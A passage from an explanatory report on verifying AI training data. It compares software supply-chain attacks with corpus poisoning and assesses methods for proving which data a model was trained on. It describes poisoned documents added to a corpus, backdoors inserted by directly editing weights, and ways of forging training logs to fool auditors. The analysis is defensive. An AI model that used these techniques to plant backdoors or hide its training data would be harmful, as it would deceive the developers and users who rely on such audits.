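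At present, few images on news sites have signatures to check. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, samples images from these sites every month. In the November 2026 run of IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), 0.54% of 7,350 images from 477 sites had C2PA credentials. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that only 15 of 6,845 images had them in July. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, and four came from IPTC's own website. One of the 15 no longer matched its hash because the image had been changed after signing. The share for web text is probably lower still, since the methods for text are newer.

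*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload systems remove credentials, so some of the missing ones may once have existed. A missing credential is therefore no reason for suspicion, and a developer that rejected every unsigned page would have almost no web corpus left.

The certificates behind secure web connections let a crawler confirm that it has reached the server for a certain domain, but they don't fill this gap, because they leave no signature on the page that the crawler can show to others. A crawler also can't tell from a certificate whether the domain has changed owners. Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains and obtained valid certificates for them.

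### Signed datasets and models

Signing a finished dataset is much easier than signing millions of separate pages. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, lets developers sign with an online identity, such as an email account, so they don't have to look after a long-lived secret key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has built a format for AI on top of Sigstore. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer lists every file with its hash and then signs the list. The list can cover a model's weights, settings and datasets together.

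Companies have mostly used signing for models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. In April, Google (2025) described signing datasets as a future extension. The format that followed in June could include dataset files, but Maruseac and colleagues still listed information about training data sources as future work. A signed model may therefore come with no signed information about its corpus. Even if the same signed list includes the weights and a dataset, the signature doesn't show that the developer trained the weights on that dataset.

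The format also accepts certificates that signers issue to themselves and keys with no certificate. In these cases, the hospital can confirm that the same key signed two releases, but it needs another way to find out whose key it is.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) goes further and proposes a signed record for every processing step, kept in a log that only allows additions. An auditor could follow the example crawl from the raw files through each filter to the final corpus. The threats the paper considers include producers who misdescribe or omit their inputs. Signing each step makes it harder to swap files during processing, but someone still has to vouch for the description of the raw files.

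A signature is useful mainly because it identifies the signer. If the hospital learns that a dataset contains malicious text, it knows who released the dataset and can stop using that supplier's data, and the supplier can't plausibly deny having signed it. A valid signature doesn't show that the text is sound, and C2PA doesn't judge whether the statements in its credentials are true. The signer's identity can also be misleading, because an attacker who takes over a publisher's release process can obtain a genuine signature for malicious files, as happened in the compromise of the TanStack JavaScript packages.

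## What compromised software packages show about signed provenance

Software developers have signed their releases for decades, and attackers have looked for ways around the signatures for about as long. Few developers publish a signed data record for a training corpus, so the best guide to how well one would resist attack is the set of attacks that got around software signatures. The relevant records in each case are the software bill of materials (SBOM), the publisher's signature, and a build attestation, which names the system that built a program and the source code it used.

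### SolarWinds, xz Utils and Log4j

In December 2020, a security firm discovered that attackers had broken into SolarWinds' build system and inserted malicious code into Orion, its network-monitoring software, during compilation. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out as a routine update, which up to 18,000 customers installed. An SBOM would have listed Orion's components correctly, because the malicious code was inside one of SolarWinds' own files, and a build attestation would have correctly named SolarWinds' system as the builder. The only check likely to have worked was to compile the same source code on a separate machine and compare the two programs.

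Someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work for about two years on xz Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, became a maintainer, and released two malicious versions in early 2024. Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases, so checking the signatures would not have revealed the attack. But a script that activated the malicious code was in the release files and missing from the public source repository. An attestation that tied each release to the repository would have exposed the mismatch, or forced Jia Tan to put the script where others could read it. Instead, a Microsoft engineer found the attack after noticing that logins took half a second longer than usual.

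Log4j is the case where an inventory helps most. In 2021, researchers reported a serious flaw in this library, which a huge number of Java programs use to keep logs. The flaw was in the genuine package, not a compromised one, so checking signatures or attestations would not have revealed it. Companies struggled to find out which of their products contained Log4j, often because it was a component of another component. A company with good SBOMs could find those products with a search.

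### Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026

Trivy is a free tool that scans software for known flaws. Aqua Security (2026), the company behind it, reports that attackers took a privileged credential from Trivy's automated build environment in late February. On 19 March they used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of the scanner and of two add-ons that run it on GitHub. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, they also moved one add-on's version labels to malicious code. A developer could therefore get different code than the week before by requesting the add-on with the same label, but not with the same hash.

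LiteLLM is a library that lets programs call many language models through one interface. On 24 March, the automated pipeline that tests, builds and publishes its releases ran Trivy without specifying a version. Snyk found that the malicious code copied LiteLLM's credential for PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. The attackers then appear to have uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the pipeline. These versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

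An SBOM for LiteLLM would not have mentioned Trivy, because a scanner that runs during the build is not part of the finished program. A missing attestation would not have stood out either, because LiteLLM only began to publish through a verifiable pipeline after the attack. Comparing the uploaded packages with LiteLLM's public repository would have revealed the mismatch, since the malicious code had never been in the repository. LiteLLM later made this comparison for its releases since version 1.78.0 and found that all those before the compromised ones matched.

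### Axios and the missing attestation

A week later, attackers took over Axios, which JavaScript programs use to send web requests. Datadog Security Labs counted 174,000 other packages that depend on it. According to the lead maintainer's account, which Solar Designer (2026) quoted on a security mailing list, the attackers posed as the founder of a real company, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and arranged a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer installed what looked like a missing update, which gave the attackers access to the account used to publish Axios on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. They published two malicious versions on 31 March and deleted the first user reports about them. The versions stayed on npm until 03:15 UTC, almost three hours after the first one appeared.

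Users could have noticed the Axios compromise by checking provenance records. Axios had released version 1.14.0 through trusted publishing, in which a registry accepts packages from a named workflow on a build platform without a stored long-lived credential. The attackers published 1.14.1 directly from the maintainer's account. VentureBeat reports that the malicious versions had no provenance attestation and that an older credential had remained valid alongside trusted publishing. Anyone comparing the two releases could have seen that the attestation was missing from 1.14.1, but npm had no rule to reject the release for that reason.

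An SBOM could have helped here too. The new version depended on plain-crypto-js, a package the attackers had first put on npm less than a day earlier. A program that compared the component lists of the two versions could have flagged it.

### TanStack and what SLSA provenance asserts

TanStack is a collection of JavaScript libraries, one of which has more than 12 million downloads a week. On 11 May, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. TanStack's *Postmortem* found that the attacker, who had not stolen any npm credentials in advance, proposed a change to the project's code, as any outsider can. An automated workflow ran the proposed code to measure its effect on package size, which left altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used. When a maintainer later merged an unrelated fix, the release workflow loaded the altered files,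 which took the short-lived credential for trusted publishing and sent malicious packages straight to npm.

The packages had valid attestations. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance.

The attestations followed SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software as it passes from source code to user. SLSA build provenance identifies the system that built a package, the source repository, the workflow and the settings. The provenance for the malicious packages listed GitHub's build machines, TanStack's repository and TanStack's release workflow. SLSA (2026) confirms in its response to the attack that all of this was accurate. The attacker's code had run on those machines in that workflow, so a customer who checked for the expected builder would have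 seen nothing wrong.

Much of the argument since then concerns SLSA's levels. Build Level 2 requires a hosted platform to build the package and sign the provenance. This stops an impostor who controls neither the real repository nor its workflow. Build Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate builds, so that no build can plant files in another's cache, reach the signing credentials or alter a later build's environment. Several reports said that the TanStack packages had met Level 3, but the SLSA project replies that npm's built-in provenance only reaches Level 2, and that a Level 3 platform would have prevented the attack.

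This claim is convincing, even though SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard. According to TanStack's account, the attack needed both the shared cache and the exposed credential, and Level 3 forbids both. Users still have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow that developers currently call, instead of writing their own, to reach Level 3 on GitHub. SLSA also concedes that isolation does not rule out malicious source code.

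The attack was easier to notice because the attacker's code accidentally broke TanStack's tests. Both release runs failed and skipped the normal publishing step, yet new packages still appeared on npm. An alert for packages published during failed runs could have caught this within minutes, but TanStack had no such alert, and standard tools for checking provenance do not check whether a run succeeded. TanStack learned of the attack from an outside researcher about half an hour later. It considers itself lucky, and an attacker who left the tests working might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

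### Red Hat in June, and LiteLLM again in October

The attack on Red Hat's packages began even earlier in the process. On 1 June, someone used an employee's compromised GitHub account to add malicious code to two repositories without code review, according to Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave*. This led to malicious versions of more than 30 packages. Linuxiac's *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* reports that these versions were released through trusted publishing. The getcommit.dev blog post *OIDC Provenance Didn’t Save TanStack or Red Hat* says that they too had valid SLSA attestations.

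SLSA's Build Level 3 would not have helped much here, because even a perfectly isolated build system would have built the malicious code. SLSA has separate levels for source code, which record whether somebody reviewed a change and who was involved. A customer that required this record could in principle have rejected the packages.

LiteLLM is a rare example of how attackers respond when a project improves its defences. After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing, began signing its container images, and separated testing from release. On 21 October, the company's pipeline ["built, signed and published"](LiteLLM) a malicious release, version 1.107.0.

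*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when staff accidentally put the master key for an internal tool in a public repository. They soon removed the file containing the key but never revoked it. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the tool, which held a GitHub credential belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's organisation. With that credential, the attacker collected the credentials of two engineers and tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. Strict approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's credential to switch the rules off.

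Normally, a release also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster, letting any two engineers approve a release. The attacker started the release as one engineer and approved it as another. In March, attackers had bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline. In October, the attacker took over the pipeline itself, which by then was the release route users had most reason to trust.

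The table compares what signatures and attestations would have shown in each case with the signs that could have given the problem away.

| Case | Signature or publishing account | Build attestation | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Genuine | Would have named the right builder | A second build from the same source |
| xz Utils | Genuine | Would have exposed files missing from the repository | The same mismatch |
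| Log4j | Genuine | Nothing wrong to report | None, until researchers found the flaw |
| LiteLLM, March | Genuine account, stolen credential | None, and none expected | Packages that did not match the public source |
| Axios | Genuine account, stolen credentials | Missing, although 1.14.0 had one | The missing attestation and the new dependency |
| TanStack | Genuine | Valid and accurate | Packages published during failed runs |
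| Red Hat | Genuine | Reportedly valid | Code that nobody had reviewed |
| LiteLLM, October | Genuine | Would have named LiteLLM's own pipeline | Disabled rules in the release system |

### How npm and GitHub responded

GitHub, which also runs npm, has since made several changes, few of which concern signatures. Workflows that run outsiders' code can no longer alter the cache that release workflows use, which blocks the method the TanStack attacker used. Maintainers can also choose staged publishing, which holds a finished package until a person approves it with a second form of identification. Staged publishing would have stopped TanStack's malicious releases if the maintainers had turned it on and approved only the packages they expected.

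Dependabot, GitHub's tool for keeping components up to date, now waits three days before it suggests a new version, except for security fixes. People noticed the malicious versions of LiteLLM, Axios and TanStack within hours, so a three-day wait would have protected users who updated through the tool. But the delay works only if someone else, such as a security researcher, examines the new version in the meantime. Holding back encyclopedia snapshots for a day similarly depends on volunteer editors to catch bad edits.

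### Who uses the inventory

An inventory was most useful after somebody had discovered an attack. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) describes how the company used dependency tracking to check whether any of its products contained the malicious versions. It initially found that customers did not need to do anything. In May, the malware from TanStack spread to more than 170 packages, and a malicious version of the Python package from Mistral, a French AI company, appeared in the same campaign. LiteLLM could tell its users they were safe from that package because its own code did not use it.

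The advice that victims received in 2026 suggests that many organisations could not easily look up whether they had installed a compromised version. In March, LiteLLM told users to check the installed version on each machine and shared scripts that searched the logs of automated jobs for the two compromised versions. TanStack published a list of files and entries to search for as signs of compromise. Neither advised people to consult a software bill of materials (SBOM). This is only indirect evidence about SBOM use, because it shows what the publishers recommended, not what recipients did.

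Even an organisation with good SBOMs might have needed those scripts, because an SBOM usually describes a finished product, and the malware in these packages stole credentials from the machines that installed them. A test job could install LiteLLM at 10:50, lose its credentials and shut down at 10:55 without leaving any trace in a product's component list. The list could also be out of date. If a supplier wrote its SBOM on Monday and a server automatically installed the newest LiteLLM on Tuesday, the SBOM would still show the earlier, safe version.

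The TanStack attack hit the software company Grafana Labs on 11 May. An SBOM could have identified the bad package within minutes, but it could not have shown what the attacker did with the stolen credentials. Grafana Labs was still investigating in June, when the security firm Mandiant began to search its logs. Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code that Grafana Labs delivers to users.

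### Signing a corpus from a compromised pipeline

The TanStack attack has a close equivalent in data. Suppose an attacker gets into the machines that filter the example crawl and adds 500 documents before the developer hashes the corpus. The attestation will still correctly identify the 12 Common Crawl snapshots, the filtering program and the machines. Every later check will pass, as with the false passage in the encyclopedia snapshot.

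Some of SLSA's remedies would also work for pretraining data. The developer could keep the signing key where the filtering code cannot reach it, and prevent one job from changing another's intermediate files. It could also let an independent team repeat the work. SLSA recommends this for software because an attack on one build system does not affect another. For the example crawl, the second team would run the same filters on the same public snapshots and compare the lists of document hashes. The comparison would reveal the 500 extra documents because they do not come from any of the snapshots.

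This would be harder than rebuilding a program. The team would need the developer's filtering code and classifiers, a lot of computing power, and a process that gives the same result every time. A classifier can produce slightly different scores on different hardware, so a page near the threshold may pass in one run and fail in the other. The roots would differ even if nobody had attacked either run. With hashes for individual documents, the team could at least identify the pages that differ and check whether each one exists in the snapshots.

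However, an attacker can get a malicious page into the crawl more easily by publishing it on the web. Attackers broke into software pipelines because registries accept packages only from authorised accounts and workflows. Common Crawl doesn't require sites to be authorised before it copies them. Red Hat's case is therefore a better parallel than TanStack's, because the harmful material was already there when an otherwise legitimate process began. SLSA addresses that problem with a record of code review, but most web pages have no comparable record.

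Signing the processing steps would protect a part of the process that an attacker often doesn't need to tamper with. It would still help against an insider, or against an outsider whose pages the filters keep removing.

### When a missing attestation means something

Axios users could have learned something from the missing attestation because the previous version had one. How much a missing attestation reveals depends on how common attestations are among honest releases. If *m* is the share of all releases that are malicious, *a* is the share of honest releases with an attestation, and malicious releases never have one, then:

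probability that a release without an attestation is malicious = m / (m + (1 − m)(1 − a))

Suppose one release in 10,000 is malicious. If 99% of honest releases have attestations, the probability that a release without one is malicious is about 1%, or 100 times the rate for all releases. That justifies holding the release back until someone has looked at it.

In IPTC's November sample, 0.54% of news images had content credentials. If we use that share as a rough stand-in for web pages, the probability rises only slightly, from 0.01% to 0.01005%.

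The formula also assumes that attackers cannot get attestations. This was true of the Axios attackers, who bypassed the pipeline, but not of the TanStack attacker. As attestations become normal, their absence becomes more suspicious, but attackers also have more reason to take over the systems that issue them.

### Packages compared with documents

A bill of materials works well for software partly because of the institutions that support packages. Each release has a name and a version number, and somebody has the authority to withdraw it. Scanners can also check releases against catalogues of known problems. For example, GitLab's advisory database lists TanStack's malicious versions as CVE-2026-45321.

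| | Software package | Published dataset | Web document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name and version | Name, and often a version or date | An address where the text can change |
| Who can correct it | Its maintainers or the registry | Usually a maintainer | The site's owner, who may be hard to reach |
| Catalogue of known problems | Several, searchable by version | No widely used equivalent | None for most pages |
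| How trouble shows itself | Code runs, steals credentials or contacts unfamiliar servers | Usually through inspection | The text does nothing until a model learns from it |
| Remedy | Install a clean version | Download a corrected version | Remove the page from future corpora |

Poisoned documents can take longer to detect than malicious packages, which delays the response. The malicious packages had to run to steal anything, so researchers could watch for code that behaved strangely on installation. A poisoned document can sit in a corpus for months, and its effects may appear only after training. Replacing the document with a clean copy does not repair a model that has already learned from it.

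The comparison is also weaker because a pretraining corpus is much larger. TanStack could list the 42 affected packages, and it checked all 295 of its packages within a couple of hours of the attack. The example crawl has 200 million documents, most of them from people who have no relationship with the developer and do not know that their pages are in the corpus. An author who discovers that someone altered her page last year has no registry to notify.

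The comparison with software packages fits the 40 datasets much better than the individual documents. The encyclopedia snapshot has a date, a publisher who can sign it and editors who can issue a correction. If the publisher announced that the March snapshot contained malicious edits, a developer that kept good records could find out within minutes whether it had used that snapshot. For this to work across suppliers, somebody would have to maintain a catalogue of compromised datasets, with identifiers that match those in the bills of materials.

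## Whether a developer can prove which data a model was trained on

Even if the developer of the example corpus signs both its list of 40 datasets and the hash of a finished model, the hospital still has only the developer's word that training on those datasets produced that model.

To show that the model was trained on the listed data, the developer can let an auditor repeat part of the training, train on a platform or chip that others trust, or produce a mathematical proof. Researchers have made each approach work on a small scale.

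### Repeating part of the training

An auditor could in principle retrain the whole model and compare the weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government doing this for every model would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. The two sets of weights also wouldn't match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences.

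Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a cheaper check, which they designed mainly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, at regular intervals during training. It also records the settings and which documents it used between checkpoints. An auditor can then load one checkpoint, train on the recorded documents, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. To allow for hardware noise, the auditor accepts a segment if

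distance(recomputed weights, recorded weights) < δ

where δ is a small threshold. The auditor saves time by checking only some segments, such as those in which the weights changed most.

Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) described how to fake such a log with much less computation than training takes. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that those attacks were hard to reproduce or easy to block with different settings, but introduced others that needed less computation and worked more widely. Because the check allows for noise, a forged log doesn't have to match exactly, and a forger who knows how the auditor picks segments can influence which ones are picked. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can design a provably secure version of the check without a better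 theory of how training works.

Proof-of-learning is also designed to stop a different kind of cheating from the kind a data record needs to prevent. It is meant to stop someone who has stolen a model and wants to fake a training log using little computing power. A developer hiding a collection of pirated novels has already trained the model and has real checkpoints. It only needs to lie about the documents, and may be willing to use a lot of computing power to do so.

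### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. The auditor should be able to reject a false list of documents even if the developer spends more on the forgery than it spent on training. The developer gives the auditor its data, code and checkpoints, and has to prepare for the audit before training starts.

It begins by hashing every document and then hashing all the results together with a random number *r*:

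seed = H(H(document 1) ‖ H(document 2) ‖ … ‖ H(document n) ‖ r)

The seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the documents. If the developer later deletes one novel from the list, the seed changes, and the new list gives a completely different order that doesn't fit the checkpoints. The developer also can't design documents to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it can't know what the weights will be when each document appears.

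The auditor then has to test whether the checkpoints fit the claimed order. Choi and colleagues found that a model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and that the effect fades as training continues. They measure it as

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the document

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, and held-out text is text that the developer kept out of training. If the loss is 3.2 on held-out text and 3.0 on a document, the document's memorisation is 0.2. In an honest log, the figure jumps at the first checkpoint after the document. Checkpoints that the developer made up by averaging two others don't show this jump. If the developer joins two different training runs together, the later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier documents.

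Testing 1% of the documents in this way adds about 1.3% to the computation used for the original training, not counting any segments the auditor re-runs. The main experiments trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 8.8 billion tokens. A checkpoint every 1,000 steps divided the run into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each.

The test is good at finding documents that the developer listed but left out of training. The auditor finds the size of jump that 10% of held-out documents fall below. If the developer skipped all the listed documents, about 10% of them should fall below it too. If only 5% do, the developer can have skipped at most half of them. Choi and colleagues removed 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment, and the test distinguished even the 5% removal from honest training. This would matter to a regulator if a developer falsely claimed to have used safety training data.

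Secret additions are much harder to find, because the auditor can't test whether the model has memorised documents the auditor doesn't know about. When the researchers added 5% extra text from GitHub to one segment, the memorisation test did not detect it. But the weights moved further than usual in that segment, and re-running it revealed the mismatch. The addition was large, though, at about 25 million tokens, or roughly 190 novels. A developer could also make the weights' movement look normal by dropping some listed documents to make room for the hidden ones, but the test for missing documents might detect this.

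Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses modest additions of data in a few segments, and that it can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. The method would therefore be of little use to the novelist. It might show the hospital that a developer had trained on roughly the listed data, but it would probably miss the 500 malicious documents from the earlier example, which make up only 0.0002% of the corpus.

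The auditor also needs access to the developer's trade secrets and hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. The experiments were small. Training the larger *Olmo 3* model, which has 32 billion parameters, on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 160,000 times as much computation as the GPT-2 run. Choi and colleagues tested models with up to one billion parameters and found that the memorisation effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training. Their tests are also heuristics, with no proof that they would catch a more sophisticated forgery.

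### Training on a trusted platform

A third party can run the training and sign a record of what went in and what came out, instead of checking a log afterwards. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype platform that does this. A developer uploads a model, a dataset and settings. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs an attestation and a bill of materials in CycloneDX format.

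A reader who trusts the platform and checks its signature and hashes learns that one training job took in these files and produced this model. If nobody broke the isolation, she also learns that the job used no other data, because it had no other way to receive any.

The record took about 0.4 seconds to produce, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. These were small jobs on one machine with a consumer graphics card, and the platform handles only classification and regression on images and tables. Hashing would still be fast enough to use the same idea for a language model. At one gigabyte a second, a computer could hash the 1,040 gigabytes of the example corpus in about 17 minutes.

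The bigger obstacle is that developers of large models write their own training code and run it on thousands of chips. Vandendriessche and colleagues rule out custom code because a developer could use it to falsify the record. A frontier developer would have to either hand its training to an outside platform, giving up much of its freedom to experiment, or let outsiders into its own data centre.

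An attacker who escapes from the isolated environment or steals the signing key could obtain a valid record for a false claim, much as the TanStack attacker obtained valid attestations. AIBoMGen also accepts poisoned data if the files have the right format.

### Secure hardware

Some systems rely on a chip instead of a platform's operator. Many modern processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to alter. The chip hashes the program as it starts and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The program can then hash the training data, train the model and hash the result, and the chip's signature shows which program did this.

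Atlas, the system of signed processing records by Spoczynski and colleagues, uses Intel's version of this technology. Vandendriessche and colleagues also describe Laminator and AICert. Laminator uses isolated environments to attest to a model's training and other properties. AICert relies on a security chip that records what software a machine loads when it starts. AICert links the dataset's hash, the training settings and the final weights, but only for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on much less data) in one predefined environment.

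With secure hardware, the hospital no longer has to trust the developer's staff, but it has to trust the chip maker. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from these chips by observing side effects such as timing. Somebody also has to read the program. The chip can confirm that a certain program ran, but its signature will still be valid if that program downloads a forty-first dataset halfway through.

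The most advanced measurements come from combining secure hardware with partial re-running. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report on a system that fixes the hashes of intermediate results during fine-tuning and later recomputes a random sample of those results in secure hardware. This slowed training by 11% to 36% on the models tested, one of which had 14 billion parameters. Many developers would accept that slowdown, but the system also stored between 179 and 304 gigabytes of intermediate results for every 2,048 training samples of the 14-billion-parameter model. If each document in the example corpus counted as one sample and the developer kept all the intermediate results, about 1,000 gigabytes of text would require at least 22 million gigabytes of storage.

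Xia and colleagues also describe a plan for verifying frontier runs, in which devices on the network record the traffic between chips. They list one open problem as making devices that can keep up with this traffic.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. The developer first publishes commitments, which are short fingerprints that fix the training data and the weights but keep them secret. It then expresses each training step as a set of equations and proves that the documents, the old weights and the new weights satisfy them. Some systems combine the proofs for all the steps into one, so a reader can check an entire run quickly.

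The reader doesn't have to repeat the calculations because the proof relies on random challenges. Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, which consists of very long sums. In a method called sumcheck, each challenge halves the number of terms left to deal with, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. The chance that a false sum passes is at most

(number of rounds × degree of the polynomial) / size of the number system

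For 20 rounds and a polynomial of degree 2, the numerator is 40. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a number system with about 2²⁵⁴ elements, so the chance is practically zero. For functions that don't reduce to adding and multiplying, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct values.

Such a proof is easy to check but extremely slow to produce. In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) proved every update of an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters, taking less than a second per batch of 64 images. Kaizen, the system presented in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), took 22 minutes per step on another network of about that size. Its advantage is that a single 1.4-megabyte proof covers the whole run so far, and a reader can check it in about a tenth of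 a second, however long the run.

For the larger models in this literature, all the proofs cover fine-tuning. Liao and colleagues tested language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Proving one training step on a single text took 122 to 249 seconds, plus several minutes to compute the commitments. When Xia and colleagues ran the same system on a model with 7 billion parameters and texts of 2,048 tokens, a proof took 253 seconds, about 11,000 times as long as the training step. At that rate, a developer would need about 30 years to prove one day of training on the same hardware. Pretraining should be even slower to prove, because it changes all the weights.

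Proving time is less of a problem for fine-tuning because the runs are short. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step, depending on the size of the added matrices. A developer could therefore prove a run of 10,000 steps in two to four days, and a reader could check the combined proof in 0.13 seconds on a laptop. This would be practical for a company that adapts an existing model to medical records.

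Some published proofs establish less about training data than they appear to. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a "proof of training" that takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, a figure calculated from tests of separate operations. But it only proves how well the finished model scores on text that an auditor chooses. It doesn't cover the training data or the training steps, so a developer could use it to support a claim about performance but not one about the corpus. *ZKPROV* (2025) does tie a model to a signed dataset, but it saves time by not proving every training step, so the mathematics alone can't show that training on the dataset produced the weights.

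Even a full proof may cover a slightly different computation from the one the developer ran. Developers usually train with floating-point numbers, which are rounded, while these proofs need whole numbers or fixed-point numbers. The proof software can also contain mistakes. Xia and colleagues found that in a modified version of one system for proving a model's outputs, they could change the model's weights and the proof would still pass.

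The table compares the methods by what they have achieved so far.

| Method | What the reader has to trust | Scale of the tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data | An auditor with access to the data and weights | 124 million parameters, 8.8 billion tokens | 1.3% of training, plus any segments re-run |
| AIBoMGen | The platform's operator and software | Small models on one consumer graphics card | About 0.4 seconds per run |
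| Sampled checks in secure hardware | The chip maker and the program | Fine-tuning, up to at least 14 billion parameters | 11–36% slower training, plus storage |
| Proof of every update (zkDL, Kaizen) | The mathematics and the code | About 10 million parameters | From under 1 second to 22 minutes per step |
| Proof of LoRA fine-tuning (zkLoRA) | The mathematics, the code and the original model | 13 billion parameters, nearly all unchanged | 2 to 4 minutes per step, plus commitments |

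None of these tests comes close to the scale of a frontier pretraining run. The larger *Olmo 3* model has about 3,200 times as many parameters as the networks in zkDL and Kaizen. Its first stage of training took nearly 700,000 steps of about 8 million tokens each, and the leading companies' runs are probably much larger.

### Why "and on nothing else" is harder to prove

A developer can show that it used a particular document by pointing to the point in the run when the model trained on that document and began to predict it better. To show that it used nothing else, the developer has to account for every change to the weights between the random starting point and the finished model.

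Re-running a random sample of segments gives an auditor only a chance of catching undeclared data. Suppose a developer divides its run into 1,000 segments and adds pirated novels to 10 of them. An auditor that re-runs 20 segments at random, using 2% of the compute used for training, has about an 18% chance of picking at least one of the 10. If the developer had added novels to half the segments, the auditor would almost certainly pick one. Re-running an altered segment reveals the extra text only if that text changed the weights by more than the allowance for noise. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to catch a developer that lied about a large part of its corpus, but it is unlikely to find a single book.

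A complete zero-knowledge proof would rule out secret additions because it would show that each training step started from the weights the previous step produced and used only documents in the committed list. A trusted platform can provide the same guarantee with less computation if it controls the whole run.

In both cases, the guarantee covers nothing after the training run. A developer could complete an honest run, train the model for another day on pirated novels, and release the result. The hospital would notice because the hash of the released model wouldn't match the one in the record. But developers also have innocent reasons to change a finished model, such as storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. These changes alter the hash too, so the record would have to cover every step up to the release.

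Choi and colleagues also note that someone could insert a backdoor without any data, by making small edits directly to the weights, and that their tests wouldn't detect these edits. A complete list of training documents wouldn't reveal the edits either, so the claim "trained on these data and on nothing else" could be true of a model that an attacker had tampered with.

The proof also shows only which files the developer used, not whether they are labeled accurately. If the developer put the pirated novels in its web crawl files, it could truthfully prove that it had trained only on the 40 listed datasets. The novelist needs to know what the files contain, and ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), could help her. The developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can later ask a question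 about the committed data, such as whether they include a passage from her book, and receive a provably correct answer without seeing the corpus. But the figures Liang and colleagues give for ZkAudit are for an image model with 3.5 million parameters, and each training step took more than five minutes to prove.

### Earlier models and synthetic text

Many developers start from a model that somebody else trained. In the scheme by Jia and colleagues, a run has to start from random weights or from a model with its own valid proof. A fine-tuned model would therefore need an unbroken series of proofs back to the first pretraining run. No such series exists if the original developer kept its corpus secret and saved no evidence.

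The systems that work on large models avoid this problem by taking the original model as given. Liao and colleagues prove that fine-tuning a model with LoRA on certain data changed it in a certain way, but not how the original weights were produced. AIBoMGen records the hash of the developer's starting model, and Vandendriessche and colleagues leave linking the records of successive models to future work. A proof of how a developer fine-tuned the medical model in OWASP's example would therefore give the hospital no information about Llama 3's pretraining corpus.

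Proofs of training have a similar gap when the data includes synthetic text. A proof shows that the developer trained on that exact text, but not which model wrote it or what data that model was trained on.

A developer may soon be able to prove which model wrote a piece of synthetic text. Proving a model's output is much easier than proving its training. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system, Attestable, that proves 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters on a single high-end chip. At that speed, 100 chips could prove the origin of a billion tokens of synthetic text in a little over two days. The proof would identify the model by its weights, but showing what data that model was trained on would require a proof of its training too.

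## Whether outsiders can catch a false or incomplete list

Few developers supply a proof of training, so a reader who doubts a data bill of materials usually has only the model to examine. Suppose the developer of the example corpus left the forty-first dataset, the pirated novels, off its record, and the novelist suspects that the dataset included her books. She can give the model passages from her books and look for signs that it learned from them.

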